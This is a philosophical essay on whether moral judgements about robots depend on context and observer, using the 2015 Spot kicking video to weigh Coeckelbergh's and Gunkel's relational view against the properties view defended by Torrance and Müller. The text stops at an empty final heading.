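# How Moral Judgements About Robots Depend on the Context and the Observer

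## What it means for a moral judgement about a robot to depend on context and observer

Moral judgements about the same robot vary with the setting and with the person judging. Philosophers who study how we ought to treat robots disagree about what this variation means. Some attribute it to error, because they think many people are confused about what a robot is. Others think moral concern for a robot arises from how people interact with it, so they expect judgements to vary. Both groups can find support for their view in a video from 2015.

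The Next Web's *Boston Dynamics shows off new robot dog* (2015) reports that Boston Dynamics, a robotics company then owned by Google, presented a four-legged robot named Spot on 9 February 2015. In the video, Spot climbs stairs, walks up hills and trots through the company's offices, where employees kick it hard in the side and it staggers but stays upright. The engineers wanted to show that Spot could keep its balance, because a legged robot weighing 160 pounds (73 kg) is of little use if a shove can topple it. Kicking is a standard test for such machines in development, as Business Insider explained when a clip surfaced of Google's co-founder Larry Page kicking Spot in front of laughing onlookers. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told CNN that he found the test impressive because a robot usually falls over when kicked like that. Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015) reprinted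 his remarks.

Many viewers saw abuse. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, opens his essay *Why Care About Robots?* (2018) with some of their comments, including "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog, just seems wrong". The animal rights organisation PETA said that it would lose no sleep over the incident, but that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate. Other viewers were unmoved. Woollaston (2015), writing for MailOnline, quoted one who called the robot a piece of sheet metal and another who asked whether it is cruel to kick a hammer. Perhaps the most instructive comment came from a Reddit user quoted in CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015). He knew that Spot was not sentient but would still feel "a twinge of guilt" after kicking it, so his guilt would not come from a false belief about the machine.

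A viewer who thinks that the engineers wronged Spot gives it *moral consideration*, meaning that she takes it into account for its own sake when she judges how people should act. Someone who wants the kicking to stop because the robot might fall on a bystander, or because Google paid for it, gives Spot no moral consideration. Moral consideration comes in degrees, and rights are a strong form of it. An entity has *moral status*, or moral standing, if we owe it moral consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering we have some reason to avoid for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for other beings. People may give moral consideration to a thing that lacks moral status, and they have often withheld it from beings that had that status.

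Such concern for Spot is odd, because its makers designed it to walk, not to keep anyone company. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) defines a *social robot* as a robot designed to interact with human beings in interpersonal ways. Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal that some people find soothing to hold, is a familiar example. But people also respond socially to machines that nobody designed for the purpose. The usual explanation is *anthropomorphism*, the tendency to attribute human characteristics to things that are not human, which also leads people to see faces in random patterns and social meaning in the movements of geometric figures. The characteristics people attribute to Spot are mostly a dog's. For a moment in the video the robot seems to cower, and The Independent's *Robot dog* says this was almost certainly due to projection, together with the mechanism that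 keeps the machine upright. Philosophers in this debate call the cowering an apparent feature, because it belongs to the robot as people experience it, whatever the robot is like inside.

*Mind attribution* is narrower than anthropomorphism and means crediting an entity with mental capacities. Psychologists divide these capacities into two groups, which Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) describe in *I saw it on YouTube!* as experience and agency. Experience covers feelings such as pain, pleasure and hunger, while agency covers planning, memory and self-control. In earlier studies they review, people granted robots agency much more readily than experience. A viewer may therefore believe that Spot plans its way round an obstacle but deny that the kick hurts. Many moral theories rely on the second judgement rather than the first.

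### What could give a robot moral status

Sharkey's view of the ethics was short: kicking the robot would be wrong only if the robot could feel pain. (He did add a caution, that many philosophers have taken animals for clockwork and still held that we must be kind to them.) This is an instance of the *properties view*, on which moral status depends on what an entity is. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, where he argues against the view, sets out its reasoning in three lines:

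1. Entity x has property p.
2. Any entity that has property p has moral status s.
3. Therefore, entity x has moral status s.

Most people will accept the conclusion if x is a living dog and p is the capacity to suffer. But nearly everyone supposes that the first line, that x has p, is false of the robot Spot. Nyholm and colleagues report that most authors on the question doubt that current robots have properties such as sentience or rationality. The form of the argument does not settle which property matters. In animal ethics, Peter Singer has defended the capacity to suffer and Tom Regan being the "subject of a life", though both reason in the same three lines. The assumption that moral status depends on an entity's properties also shapes how the problem is stated. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, for instance, includes the property, or set of properties, that grounds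 moral status among the three things a theory of moral status has to specify.

The three lines make p sufficient for moral status but leave open whether it is necessary. Given that whatever can suffer has moral status and that Spot cannot suffer, it does not follow that Spot lacks moral status, since it might have that status on other grounds. Excluding Spot requires the stronger premise that *only* what can suffer has moral status, which Sharkey asserts by using the word "only". That premise may well be true, but it needs its own defence, and evidence about what goes on inside a robot cannot provide one.

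On the *relational view*, an entity's moral status arises in its relations with those who deal with it. The view's best-known defenders, the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, hold in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025) that people first respond to another being as one that matters, and then find properties in it that seem to justify the response.

If relations matter in this way, then it also matters who meets the robot and where. Judgements are *context-dependent* when they vary with the situation, role, relationship or social setting in which someone meets the robot. They are *subject-dependent* when they vary with the observer's history, culture and ways of seeing, whether that observer uses, watches or judges the robot. Both context and observer varied in the Spot video. The engineers had different training from the viewers and a different familiarity with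 the machine, but they were also at work running a test, while the viewers were only watching a screen. Separating the two influences requires holding one constant, either by showing two people the same clip or by placing the same person first in the laboratory and then at home with a robot pet.

### Four claims about dependence

"It depends on the context and the observer" can mean at least four things.

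1. People's judgements about robots vary.
2. The right way to treat a robot varies because circumstances differ, while one principle holds throughout.
3. The moral status of a robot varies with the relation in which it stands to people.
4. The truth of a judgement about a robot varies with the person or group that makes it.

Moral judgements about robots observably vary, and hardly anyone disputes this. The comments on the Spot video illustrate the variation, but a study by Küster and colleagues provides better data. They recruited 160 people online and showed some of them a clip in which a person harms Spot. These participants then rated the person's behaviour on a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). The average was 3.91, just below the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.44, so the ratings must have fallen on both sides of the midpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia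 of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes a broader empirical claim, called descriptive moral relativism, that deep and widespread moral disagreements exist across societies. Despite the name, someone can accept this claim and still think that one side in every such disagreement is wrong.

A believer in fixed principles can also accept the claim about circumstances. In the summer of 2015, vandals in Philadelphia tore the head and arms off HitchBOT, a robot that two researchers had sent hitchhiking across the United States. Boston Dynamics kicked its own robot to test whether it would stay upright. Someone who holds that robots have no moral status can condemn the vandals and excuse the engineers on the single principle that people should not destroy what belongs to others. The principle can also cover an owner's attachment to a robot. When Sony stopped supporting its older AIBO robot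 dogs, some owners in Japan held funeral ceremonies for them, and kicking one of those dogs would have hurt its owner badly. Nyholm and colleagues attribute this reasoning to the philosopher Vincent Müller, who holds that someone who mistreats a social robot may wrong its owner but can no more wrong the robot than a pencil or a toaster.

*Descriptive relativism* (Wong, 1998) notes that societies may differ in their moral beliefs because they apply the same values under different conditions, though relativists reply that many disagreements can't be explained this way. Different conditions can't fully explain the disagreement over Spot, because the viewers all saw the same robot, kick and owner. They could still have disagreed about the facts if some of them believed that Spot felt the kick, but the Reddit user who expected to feel guilty agreed with the sheet-metal camp about the facts.

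A relationalist can hold that a robot's moral status varies with its relations to people. For example, two Paro seals might come from the same production run. One is still in its box in a warehouse, while the other has spent a year in the arms of a nursing-home resident who talks to it, strokes it and takes care not to drop it. Müller would allow that a nurse should handle the resident's seal gently for the resident's sake. A relationalist can go further and hold that the seal itself has acquired some claim to gentle treatment, which the seal in the warehouse lacks, even though an engineer who opened both would find no difference between them. The two views may lead to the same practical advice, but we can tell them apart by asking for whose sake the nurse should take care, and what she should do once the resident has died and left no family.

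A moral judgement about a robot can depend on context and observer in these ways without its truth being relative. A debt exists only between a debtor and a creditor, yet it is true for everybody that the debtor owes the money. In the same way, the resident's seal could have a status that depends on her relation to it, and a visitor who denied this would be mistaken. The claim that truth varies with the judge is much stronger. Suppose that two people watch the Spot video and disagree about whether the kick was wrong. On this view, both may be right, each by the standards of his or her own group, and no further standard decides between them. Philosophers call this metaethical relativism, which Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines as the doctrine that there is no single true or most justified morality. He distinguishes it from normative relativism, the doctrine that it is wrong to pass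 judgement on, or interfere with, the practices of people whose morality differs from one's own. Someone could think that moral truth about robots is relative to a culture and still feel free to criticise how another culture treats robots.

Variation in people's judgements does not entail any of the other three claims. Suppose that only the capacity to suffer confers moral status, that Spot does not suffer, and that half of the viewers pity it because it moves like a dog. Suppose too that nothing else about the kick matters morally, neither the property nor anyone's feelings. Judgements then vary as widely as they did in 2015, but the right treatment of Spot, its moral status and the truth about both do not vary. Conversely, if everyone in a society had grown up with the same opinion of robots, there would be no disagreement to observe, but the truth of that opinion could still be relative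 to the society. Disagreement might nevertheless be *evidence* for some kind of relativism, for instance if it persisted after every correction of fact and every effort at impartiality. Wong says that much of the debate about relativism concerns whether actual diversity gives such support.

Writers on robots do not always mark which claim they are making. In his 2018 essay, Coeckelbergh writes that "descriptively" a robot's moral standing depends on how people talk about it and to it. The adverb keeps this close to an observation about behaviour; without it, the sentence would be a thesis about moral status. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* he welcomes "a plurality of truths", which sounds like metaethical relativism, but on the same page he insists that some ascriptions of moral status are better than others, which many relativists would find hard to say. In the abstract of a talk, *Is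 It Wrong to Kick a Robot?*, he similarly writes that it is sometimes best to postpone judgement until we know more about what is happening, but that this does not make everything acceptable. He is most naturally read as accepting the claim about relations while trying to avoid the claim that anyone's judgement is as good as anyone else's, though it is open to question whether he can accept the first without the second.

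### What is in dispute

These distinctions lead to three disputes. One is about what the variation in judgements shows. If people become reluctant to strike a robot once it has a name, a defender of the properties view will say they are mistaken to let the name influence them, while a relationalist will say the name has changed their relationship to the robot. The finding is consistent with both accounts. Experiments can establish what influences people's judgements, and whether people care about a robot before or after they attribute a mind to it, but showing which influences ought to affect their judgements requires an argument.

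The two views also disagree about what consistency requires, given that we should treat cases alike unless they differ in a morally relevant way. On the properties view, the two Paro seals are alike and so are owed the same treatment, while the relational view holds that the year one of them spent in the resident's arms may be a relevant difference. Critics reply that if a relation can count as a relevant difference, almost any inconsistency can be excused, and two people could treat the same robot in opposite ways without either being at fault.

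The remaining dispute has no close parallel in the ethics of animals, at least wild ones, because designers choose how a robot looks and behaves. Paro, for example, looks like a seal pup because its designers wanted it to. Nyholm and colleagues describe how roboticists give social robots facial expressions, personalities and even genders to draw on the human tendency to anthropomorphise, and some ethicists regard the result as deception. Sharkey similarly said of Spot that the more lifelike or animal-like a thing is, the more human qualities we attribute to it, and that designers have used this for years, even in the shapes of cars. Boston Dynamics dressed one of its robots as a reindeer. If apparent features can ground moral consideration, then the people who choose a robot's costume, gait and voice help determine what others owe it.

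## The view that moral consideration arises in the relation with the robot

Coeckelbergh argued that a robot's apparent features can be a ground for moral consideration, without assuming that robots feel anything. In *Do zombie robots have rights?*, a talk at the University of Sussex, Coeckelbergh (2010) predicted that engineers would at most build "robot zombies", machines that imitate consciousness and emotion without having either. He still wanted to justify the intuition that we should give some consideration to robots that take part in social life. His full argument, published the same year, begins with his criticisms of the properties view.

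### Faults in the properties view

One of Coeckelbergh's complaints about the properties view is that it sets the bar too high. No robot in 2010 was conscious or sentient, so a theory that requires consciousness or sentience gave little help in deciding how to treat existing robots. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders lowered the bar by proposing interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as criteria. Coeckelbergh replies that a newborn baby is neither very interactive nor very autonomous, yet we want to give it a high moral status. His complaint about the high bar is his weakest, because a defender of the properties view will say that the theory does give a clear answer about existing robots, which is that we owe them nothing for their own sake. Only someone who already believes that some of them deserve better would see that answer as a defect.

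The example of the baby is also an objection to theories that set demanding conditions for moral status. Animal ethicists call this the argument from marginal cases. If moral status requires rationality, then small children and some very old people lack it, and perhaps we all lose it when we fall asleep. The objection applies only to theories that make such a property necessary for moral status, and it is stronger against rationality than against the capacity to suffer, which babies have and people keep while asleep.

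Coeckelbergh's main objection to the properties view concerns knowledge. Anyone who applies the view has to know which property matters and then show that a particular animal or robot has it. Regan and Singer disagreed about which property matters, and it is hard to see what would prove that a given creature is the subject of a life. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh asks whether we have a "Book of Values" in which to look up the answer.

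Coeckelbergh also objects to theories that base moral consideration on the human side, such as on the owner's property rights or the good character of the person who treats a robot kindly. If I am kind to robots only to develop my own compassion, one pet robot may give me all the practice I need, and I can neglect the rest. He thinks such consideration is hardly moral, because its justification lies wholly in the person who gives it. He wants a justification that also involves the robot but does not require us to know what the robot is like inside.

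### From real features to apparent ones

His solution is to drop the requirement that we know the robot's real features with certainty. We need only experience its features as they appear to us in a concrete relation with it, and in the wider society to which that relation belongs.

Moral consideration, he says, is "extrinsic". People attribute it to an entity in the course of their dealings with it, and they do not find it inside the entity, as if everything carried its moral status around in a "moral backpack". The entity's features still count, and people will go on citing them as reasons. But the features that count are apparent ones. A viewer who objects to the kicking of Spot because the robot cowered is, on this account, citing a perfectly good kind of reason, although nothing in the machine was afraid. (Critics such as the philosopher Henrik Sætra reply that the properties have simply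 come back in disguise, because how we relate to a thing depends on what it is like.)

Our experience of these features depends on context. Coeckelbergh draws on feminist ethics, and his references include Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings, who objected that standard moral theories rely on general principles and neglect the particular relationships in which people care for one another. He extends this objection to robots, arguing that we cannot decide what to do about a robot from abstract principles alone and also need to look at how people in a particular setting come to give it consideration. A companion robot in a nursing home and a drone in a military control room raise different questions, even if both run the same software.

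Experience also depends on the subject, Coeckelbergh's word for the observer. He takes this point from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the standpoint of the person who has it. Phenomenologists hold that consciousness is always directed towards an object, as fear is always fear of something. They call this directedness *intentionality*, which here does not mean intending to act. Coeckelbergh uses this idea to argue that consciousness always has an object, but that we know objects only as they appear to us. He therefore rejects both the idealist view that the robot exists only in the observer's mind and the realist view that we can know it as it is apart from any observer. He concludes that moral significance lies in the relation between the robot and the observer rather than in either one.

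Coeckelbergh argues that this relation takes its form from a social context that exists before anyone starts to argue about morality, and that the standard theories have such a context too. Utilitarianism and theories of rights grew up in modern societies that put great weight on individuals and their preferences. He does not say that this origin makes them false, but he thinks that noticing it lets us compare our treatment of robots with how people in other times and places have treated non-humans. He calls the resulting picture a "social ecology", a web of human and non-human entities that depend on and adapt to one another. Robots belong to it as long as they participate in social life. He expects living with intelligent robots to change people somewhat as well.

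The two kinds of criteria can be combined. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren did this for living things, in a theory on which moral status depends partly on an entity's own properties and partly on its relations. Coeckelbergh says he has no objection to multiple criteria as such, but he thinks this combination hides a conflict, because on the properties view society is a collection of separate individuals, and on his own view it is not. That conflict may be real, but it is between theories of society, and a person can still hold that a seal's capacity to suffer and its place in a family each give us a reason to treat it well.

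### What shapes the way a robot appears

Coeckelbergh saw that if relations replaced properties as the basis of moral status, a philosopher could treat them as one more set of facts to look up, and a sceptic could then ask how we know about them. In *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), a book on how people come to ascribe moral status to animals and machines, he therefore asks under what conditions an entity can appear to someone as having a certain moral status, rather than what moral status is. He insists that he is not offering a better description of moral reality. Gunkel (2013), in *Mark Coeckelbergh*, a review of the book, describes its approach as relational, phenomenological and transcendental, a term Kant used for inquiries into what makes a kind of knowledge or experience possible.

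Language, technology, social arrangements and a culture's religious inheritance all affect how people regard a robot. A person who has only the words "machine" and "it" for a robot has already partly decided how to treat it, and may see it differently once people around her begin to say "companion" or "he". Technology determines what kinds of robot people can meet. Social arrangements matter when, for example, the staff of a nursing home encourage or discourage a resident's attachment to her robot. Coeckelbergh uses Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life" for this whole background, which makes some responses to a robot easy and others nearly unthinkable. Because nobody chooses this background from scratch, he writes of moral status as something that *grows*, and doubts that philosophers can do more than influence its growth.

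*The Moral Standing of Machines* applies these ideas to the gap between what people believe about robots and how they treat them. Most people, when asked, say that robots have no moral status. Yet people who live with a robot pet take care not to "hurt" it, although they know it is a machine. On the properties view, they are making a mistake, and we can only remind them that the robot is a machine. Coeckelbergh objects that they already know this. He explains the gap by our form of life. Modern Western culture, which he traces to Descartes' division between the human soul and everything mechanical, lets us describe a robot only as a thing, but living with one produces experiences that do not fit this description.

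The explanation is plausible, but explaining a response does not justify it. In a well-known visual illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. That person's experience also conflicts with their belief, but nobody infers that the length of the lines depends on who is looking. Coeckelbergh could answer that we can check the lines with a ruler, whereas the dispute about moral status is partly about whether there is any comparable way to check. That answer is fair, but it means that the gap between belief and experience supports the relational view only if we have some other reason to doubt that there is a single correct account of a robot's status.

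Coeckelbergh argues that an entity can appear to us in several ways, none of which has priority in advance. Seeing a robot as a "mere machine" is one of these ways, and it needs defending like any other. He recommends attending to particular meetings between people and robots, and takes Donna Haraway's work on humans and animals as his model. Jacques Derrida had written about standing naked in front of his cat and wondering how she looked at him. Haraway complained that Derrida must have known how to greet the cat each morning but left this knowledge out of his philosophy. Coeckelbergh thinks that people who live with robots have similar knowledge, much of it unspoken, and that philosophers should ask them for it before saying what robots are.

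### Gunkel and the face of the other

Gunkel reached a similar position by another route. His main source is the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what there is. Levinas thought that another person makes a claim on me before I have classified her, whereas on the usual view I first find out what something is and then work out what I owe it. He called what makes this claim the *face*, by which he did not mean a person's physical features. Mersch, in *Countenance—Mask—Avatar*, describes the face as an opening to the Other and denies that it is an image one could animate at will.

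Levinas reserved the face for human beings. Gunkel removes this restriction and asks whether an animal or a robot might also confront us as an other, a question he does not try to answer by inspecting the robot. According to a review published by LSE, Gunkel's *Robot Rights* holds that the key question is how the thing we meet comes to appear before us, and how we decide to respond and take responsibility for our response, rather than whether robots can or should have rights.

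Gunkel and Coeckelbergh propose to reverse the usual order of argument and derive what a robot *is* from how we *ought* to treat it. Hume observed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to conclusions about what ought to be without explaining the step. The properties view seems to do this when it goes from "the robot is sentient" to "we ought to consider it", though the premise that whatever is sentient has moral status is meant to bridge the gap. On Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's view, we respond to the robot first and find its properties afterwards, so the mind I discover in my robot is a product of the way I treat it.

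Part of this is a psychological claim about what comes first, and experiments bear on it. The moral claim is harder to establish. The fact that people respond to something before they reason about it does not establish how they ought to respond unless the response is also fitting, and many such responses have not been. A slaveholder who treated people as property and then decided that they lacked reason did what the reversal describes. Gunkel can use this example to show how often talk of a being's properties has served to excuse exclusion, but it gives no support to trusting the first response. He needs to distinguish the claim that comes from the face, which the slaveholder ignored, from the slaveholder's response. This distinction is easy to accept among human beings. With a robot, we would have to tell a real claim from an engineered effect, and if Mersch is right that a face cannot be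 animated at will, a social robot's expressions are doubtful candidates for a real claim. Toivakainen, in *Machines and the face of ethics*, also starts from Levinas and concludes that Gunkel and the philosopher Lucas Introna distort our understanding of how we stand in relation to artefacts.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are allies, but they differ in ways that matter for robots. Gunkel in 2014 answered the question whether machines should have moral standing in the affirmative: robots and other autonomous systems can no longer be excluded from moral consideration, and perhaps never really could be. Coeckelbergh makes no such claim. He says that whether a robot appears as an other is precisely what is at issue, and adds that he personally doubts whether relations with robots can ever reach that point. He also thinks that Levinas attended too narrowly to the meeting of an "I" and a "you", since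 language and culture have shaped the meeting before it begins. And where Gunkel speaks of *deciding* who belongs to the moral community, Coeckelbergh answered in *The Moral Standing of Machines* that nobody can decide or declare such a thing. (By 2023 he had moved some way towards Gunkel, and held that people help to create moral status by declaring it.)

### What follows for particular robots

Coeckelbergh holds that it makes no sense to ask whether robots in general deserve moral consideration. Asking this means grouping a welding arm with a robot seal and treating consideration as something a robot could have apart from anyone's dealings with it. He holds that we have to ask about particular kinds of robot in particular relations, and that we cannot work out our obligations before we know those relations. He allows comparisons between kinds of relation, so his view does not reduce ethics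 to unconnected cases.

Coeckelbergh illustrates the method with pigs. Someone who holds the properties view first asks what kind of animal a pig is. Coeckelbergh would start by comparing how people treat pigs in industrial meat production with how they treat their pets, and would then try to explain and criticise the contrast. He would likewise judge social robots differently from industrial ones because of their place in human life, not their intelligence. It follows that a fairly stupid robot pet may have a stronger claim to consideration than a sophisticated machine that sorts parcels in an empty warehouse. Defenders of the properties view will find this perverse if the sorting machine ever turns out to be sentient.

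What we owe to social robots would usually fall well short of rights in the ordinary sense. Coeckelbergh suggests "soft rights", weaker than human rights, which we might give to some robots and some animals because they take part in social life. He does not say what a soft right would forbid or require. He also has misgivings about the term, because calling rights based on social relations soft implies that rights based on properties are hard, and so more secure, which he denies. He would prefer a new vocabulary but does not supply one.

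Coeckelbergh says that both supporters and opponents of robot rights can use this relational view, provided they argue from social relations. An opponent might argue, for instance, that nobody should encourage a lonely man's attachment to his robot because it keeps him from other people. That argument concerns the quality of the relation, and someone can make it without having an opinion about what goes on inside the robot.

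Coeckelbergh allows that some ways of treating a robot may be better than others. In 2010 he wrote that we can and must evaluate the differences between societies critically. He later argued that this evaluation has to take place in the particular situation and include the people who live with the robot, and that abstract reasoning may contribute but cannot settle the question. This gives us a way to hold the discussion but much less guidance on what would make one ascription of moral consideration better than another. A person who has listened to everyone in the nursing home may still not know whether the staff should humour the resident or correct her. Coeckelbergh himself left open the larger question of whether his approach can preserve the principle of equal respect for human beings, who stand in very unequal relations to one another.

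### Does the argument reach its conclusion?

The central argument can be set out in six lines.

1. On the properties view, we can justify giving moral consideration to a robot, or refusing it, only if we know which properties matter and whether the robot has them.
2. We have no direct, unmediated access to the robot, and know it only as it appears to us.
3. So we cannot have the knowledge that the properties view demands.
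4. How the robot appears depends on the observer, on the concrete relation and on the society around it.
5. Moral consideration must rest on something to which we have access.
6. So moral consideration rests on the robot's features as they appear within the relation, and moral significance lies in that relation.

Coeckelbergh does not state the fifth line explicitly, but he needs something like it to get from a problem about knowledge to a new basis for moral consideration.

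Our lack of direct access to other minds would prevent us from knowing which beings have the morally relevant properties only if all knowledge required direct access. A vet has no direct access to a dog's pain, but she watches it limp, presses the joint, sees it flinch, and knows that it is in pain as well as anyone knows such things. Coeckelbergh more or less concedes the point in *The Moral Standing of Machines*. The philosopher Steve Torrance had told him that his sceptical objection was itself Cartesian, because it assumed that we must either be certain or know nothing. Coeckelbergh agreed, and replied that we can know other beings through our relations with them, without absolute certainty. But then the properties view does not need certainty either. Its defenders can say that dogs very probably suffer and that Spot very probably does not, and act on that, so the relational view loses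 its main advantage.

The word "appears" raises a further difficulty. In the phenomenologists' sense, everything we know about the robot is an appearance, including what an engineer sees when she removes the casing and finds no part that could produce pain. The premise that we know things only as they appear is therefore no reason to give more weight to the experience of a viewer who saw the robot cower than to the engineer's. Coeckelbergh would agree that neither has priority in advance. But then the resident's view of her seal needs a separate defence, which this premise cannot provide.

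Even if we grant all the premises, the conclusion confuses how we find out that something matters with why it matters. A judge learns about a crime only from witnesses and exhibits, and different judges may interpret them differently, but whether the accused is guilty depends on what the accused did. Similarly, if a robot could suffer and we could learn of its suffering only through its cries, its suffering would still be the reason it mattered. A defender of the properties view can accept that appearances must guide consideration, and treat this as advice for people who are unsure of the facts.

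The step would be valid if moral status were only what people ascribe to each other and to other things in their relations, because there would then be no further fact for the appearances to be evidence of. Coeckelbergh comes close to this view when he calls moral status something that people construct. In *Growing Moral Relations*, however, he says he is not offering a theory of moral reality, and the claim that there is no moral status beyond what people ascribe seems to be such a theory. Without it, his argument explains how robots come to receive moral consideration, and why they receive more of it in some places than in others, but does not yet show that they are owed any.

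In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that we confer moral status according to "objectively observable, extrinsic social relationships". Coeckelbergh had already used "extrinsic" in 2010, but "objectively observable" is hard to reconcile with his claim that the experience of a robot depends on the subject. Any visitor to the nursing home can observe that the resident talks to her robot seal for two hours a day, but cannot observe as directly whether the seal is a pet to her, a baby, or a joke she shares with the nurses. If the seal's status depends on the observable interactions, any visitor can check it, and it does not depend on how the seal appears to anyone. If it depends on her experience, the visitor has to infer what is going on in her mind, so the problem of inner states now concerns the owner instead of the robot. She can at least tell us what she experiences, but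 her word would not satisfy the sceptic whom Coeckelbergh invoked against the properties view.

The chapter contains both ideas and divides them roughly between its authors. It describes Gunkel as holding that the standing of robots should depend on the roles they play in society, and Coeckelbergh as stressing human subjectivity. Because a role is public, the seal can be the ward's companion animal even if one resident finds it childish and leaves it on the windowsill. If moral consideration depends on roles, she has some reason to treat the seal gently. If it depends on her own experience of the seal, it is much less clear that she does.

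## The view that what the robot is settles how it should be treated

Suppose one resident dotes on the ward's robot seal, a neighbour leaves it on the windowsill, and they disagree about whether we owe the seal anything for its own sake. A defender of the properties view will say that one of them is wrong, because the seal is the same machine in both rooms. On this view, the setting and the observer can affect what people think we owe a robot, but they don't change what we owe it.

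Good evidence shows that our responses can mislead us. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and nearly all of them described it as the actions of living beings, mostly persons. Müller (2021) recalls this experiment in *Is it time for robot rights?* before he criticises the relational view. If we respond this way even to triangles, we can infer little about whether a kick can hurt Spot from the fact that we respond to Spot in the same way. People also make the opposite mistake, and habit or distance can lead them to overlook a mind. Torrance points out in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics* (2014) that oppressors justify brutality by denying that their victims can really suffer.

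Gunkel and Coeckelbergh instead conclude from this history that criteria such as rationality and sentience have served to exclude animals and marginalised people. The obvious reply is that the marginalised people had these properties all along. Those who denied it were mistaken or lying, and evidence could have shown that they were wrong. This reply is less convincing for animals, because a philosopher who excluded dogs for lacking reason may have been roughly right about dogs but chosen the wrong criterion.

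This explains only how variation *could* be error. The dispute is over whether soft fur, or giving a robot a name, distorts a judgement or properly informs it, so the properties view needs support from elsewhere.

### Torrance's gardener

Torrance calls his own position realism and contrasts it with the "social relationism" of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel. He imagines a household robot that works as a gardener. Whenever it mows or weeds badly, its owner treats it in ways that make it show convincing signs of distress, because of how it is designed. A realist thinks there are correct answers to whether the robot really feels distress and whether the owner's behaviour is acceptable, and that a whole society might get them wrong. A social relationist, as Torrance describes the position, thinks the answers emerge as a society develops attitudes towards such robots, and that there is no further fact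 that could make those attitudes correct or mistaken.

Torrance links the two questions by observing that much of what we experience is pleasant or unpleasant to some degree. He finds the hum of a fan mildly irritating, for example, and the voices outside his window mildly agreeable. A being with such experiences can fare well or badly from its own point of view, and ethics is centrally about how our actions affect others' welfare. He quotes Singer, who says that nothing we do to a stone affects its welfare, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because it will suffer.

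It may be very hard to find out whether a robot is more like the mouse or the stone, but Torrance denies that this makes the answer a social matter. Astronomers may argue over what would count as proof of life in a distant solar system, but their arguments don't affect whether anything lives there. He also imagines a convention of future robots debating whether *humans* are conscious, where some delegates claim that there is no fact of the matter. Most humans listening in would think this absurd, and if there is a fact about whether humans are conscious, there ought to be one about whether robots are.

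The convention makes a persuasive case for realism about consciousness. It gives weaker support to realism about moral status, because someone can believe that pain is fully real and still doubt that moral questions have objective answers. Torrance mentions such people in a footnote and disagrees with them. To infer objective moral status from suffering, he needs the further premise that suffering matters whatever anyone thinks of it.

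Realists also disagree about which property matters. Torrance says it is the capacity for conscious satisfaction or suffering. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), a critique of the relational approach, instead emphasises rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. Mosakas (2024), in *Rights for Intelligent Robots?*, holds that consciousness is necessary for moral status and that either sentience (roughly, the capacity to feel) or sapience (roughly, the capacities of a higher intelligence) is sufficient. A robot seal that could feel pain but had no self-awareness would have moral status according to Torrance and Mosakas, but might have little or none on a theory based on self-awareness. The properties view may imply that there is one right answer about the seal, but its defenders do not agree on how to find it.

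### Müller's pencils

Müller attacks the relational view by reducing it to a short argument: if I feel responsibility towards something, then it has moral status; I feel responsibility towards robots; so robots have moral status. The second premise is often true. But Müller is fond of nice pencils and expects other people to treat them with care, so by the same reasoning his pencils have moral status, which he considers close to absurd. He thinks the argument still fails if a whole society worships pencils, because its members may ask visitors to respect their customs but not to conclude that pencils have moral status. He thinks it also fails if the feeling is required to survive rational reflection. If our attitudes can give a thing moral status, he sees no good reason why they could not also take it away.

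Müller calls this a "nasty" reconstruction, and it is not quite fair to Coeckelbergh, who thought that moral status grows out of a shared way of life and that nobody can simply declare it. A relationalist could add that a pencil is a poor partner, since the seal turns its head when the resident speaks to it and the pencil does nothing. That distinction seems sensible to me, but it rests on a difference in what seals and pencils do, which is where the properties view begins. Other undemanding accounts of moral status face a similar difficulty. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* describes the objection that they extend moral status to many standard examples of things that lack it.

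### The sufferer nobody knows

If moral status arises in relations, a being without relations would have none. Mosakas calls this the problem of social isolation. Suppose that an engineer builds a robot that can suffer, locks it in a vault and dies without telling anyone it exists. A fault keeps the robot in pain for the ten years that its battery lasts. The robot now has no relations with anyone, but it seems that its pain still matters and that anyone who could end it by pressing a button would have a reason to do so. If that is right, relations are not necessary for moral status.

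One relational reply is that even the robot in the vault has relationships. According to Schröder in *Robots and Rights*, Coeckelbergh draws on the anthropologist Tim Ingold, who regards every entity as a node in a field of relationships. The robot has a maker, occupies a place in a world it shares with us, and is now the subject of a philosophical example. But if such relations are enough, everything has them, including the seal still in its box in the warehouse, and relations can no longer explain why one thing has moral status and another lacks it.

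A relationalist might instead say that questions of moral status arise only for somebody who meets the entity. When a surveyor opens the vault, she forms a relation with the robot and can judge, looking back, that its ten years of pain were terrible. This account reaches the right verdict but has more trouble explaining her reasons. She would wish that someone had come sooner because the robot was in pain, and she would not say that the pain began to matter when she opened the door.

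I think the most promising reply is that perhaps suffering is enough for moral status, and relations are another way of acquiring it. The isolated sufferer then counts for its own sake, and so may the resident's seal, even though it feels nothing. The argument from isolation does not rule this out, since it shows only that relations are unnecessary. However, a relationalist who gives this reply has given up the claim that moral status always lies in the relation.

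*On the moral status of AI entities and robots* objects that the relational approach leaves out AI systems with no social role and makes moral status depend on human recognition. Müller similarly finds it less "speciesist" to ask whether a robot meets the criteria for moral status than to let that status depend on how humans decide to respond. Relationalists usually accuse their opponents of putting human beings at the centre, but here they face that charge themselves.

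### The loved machine and the unloved man

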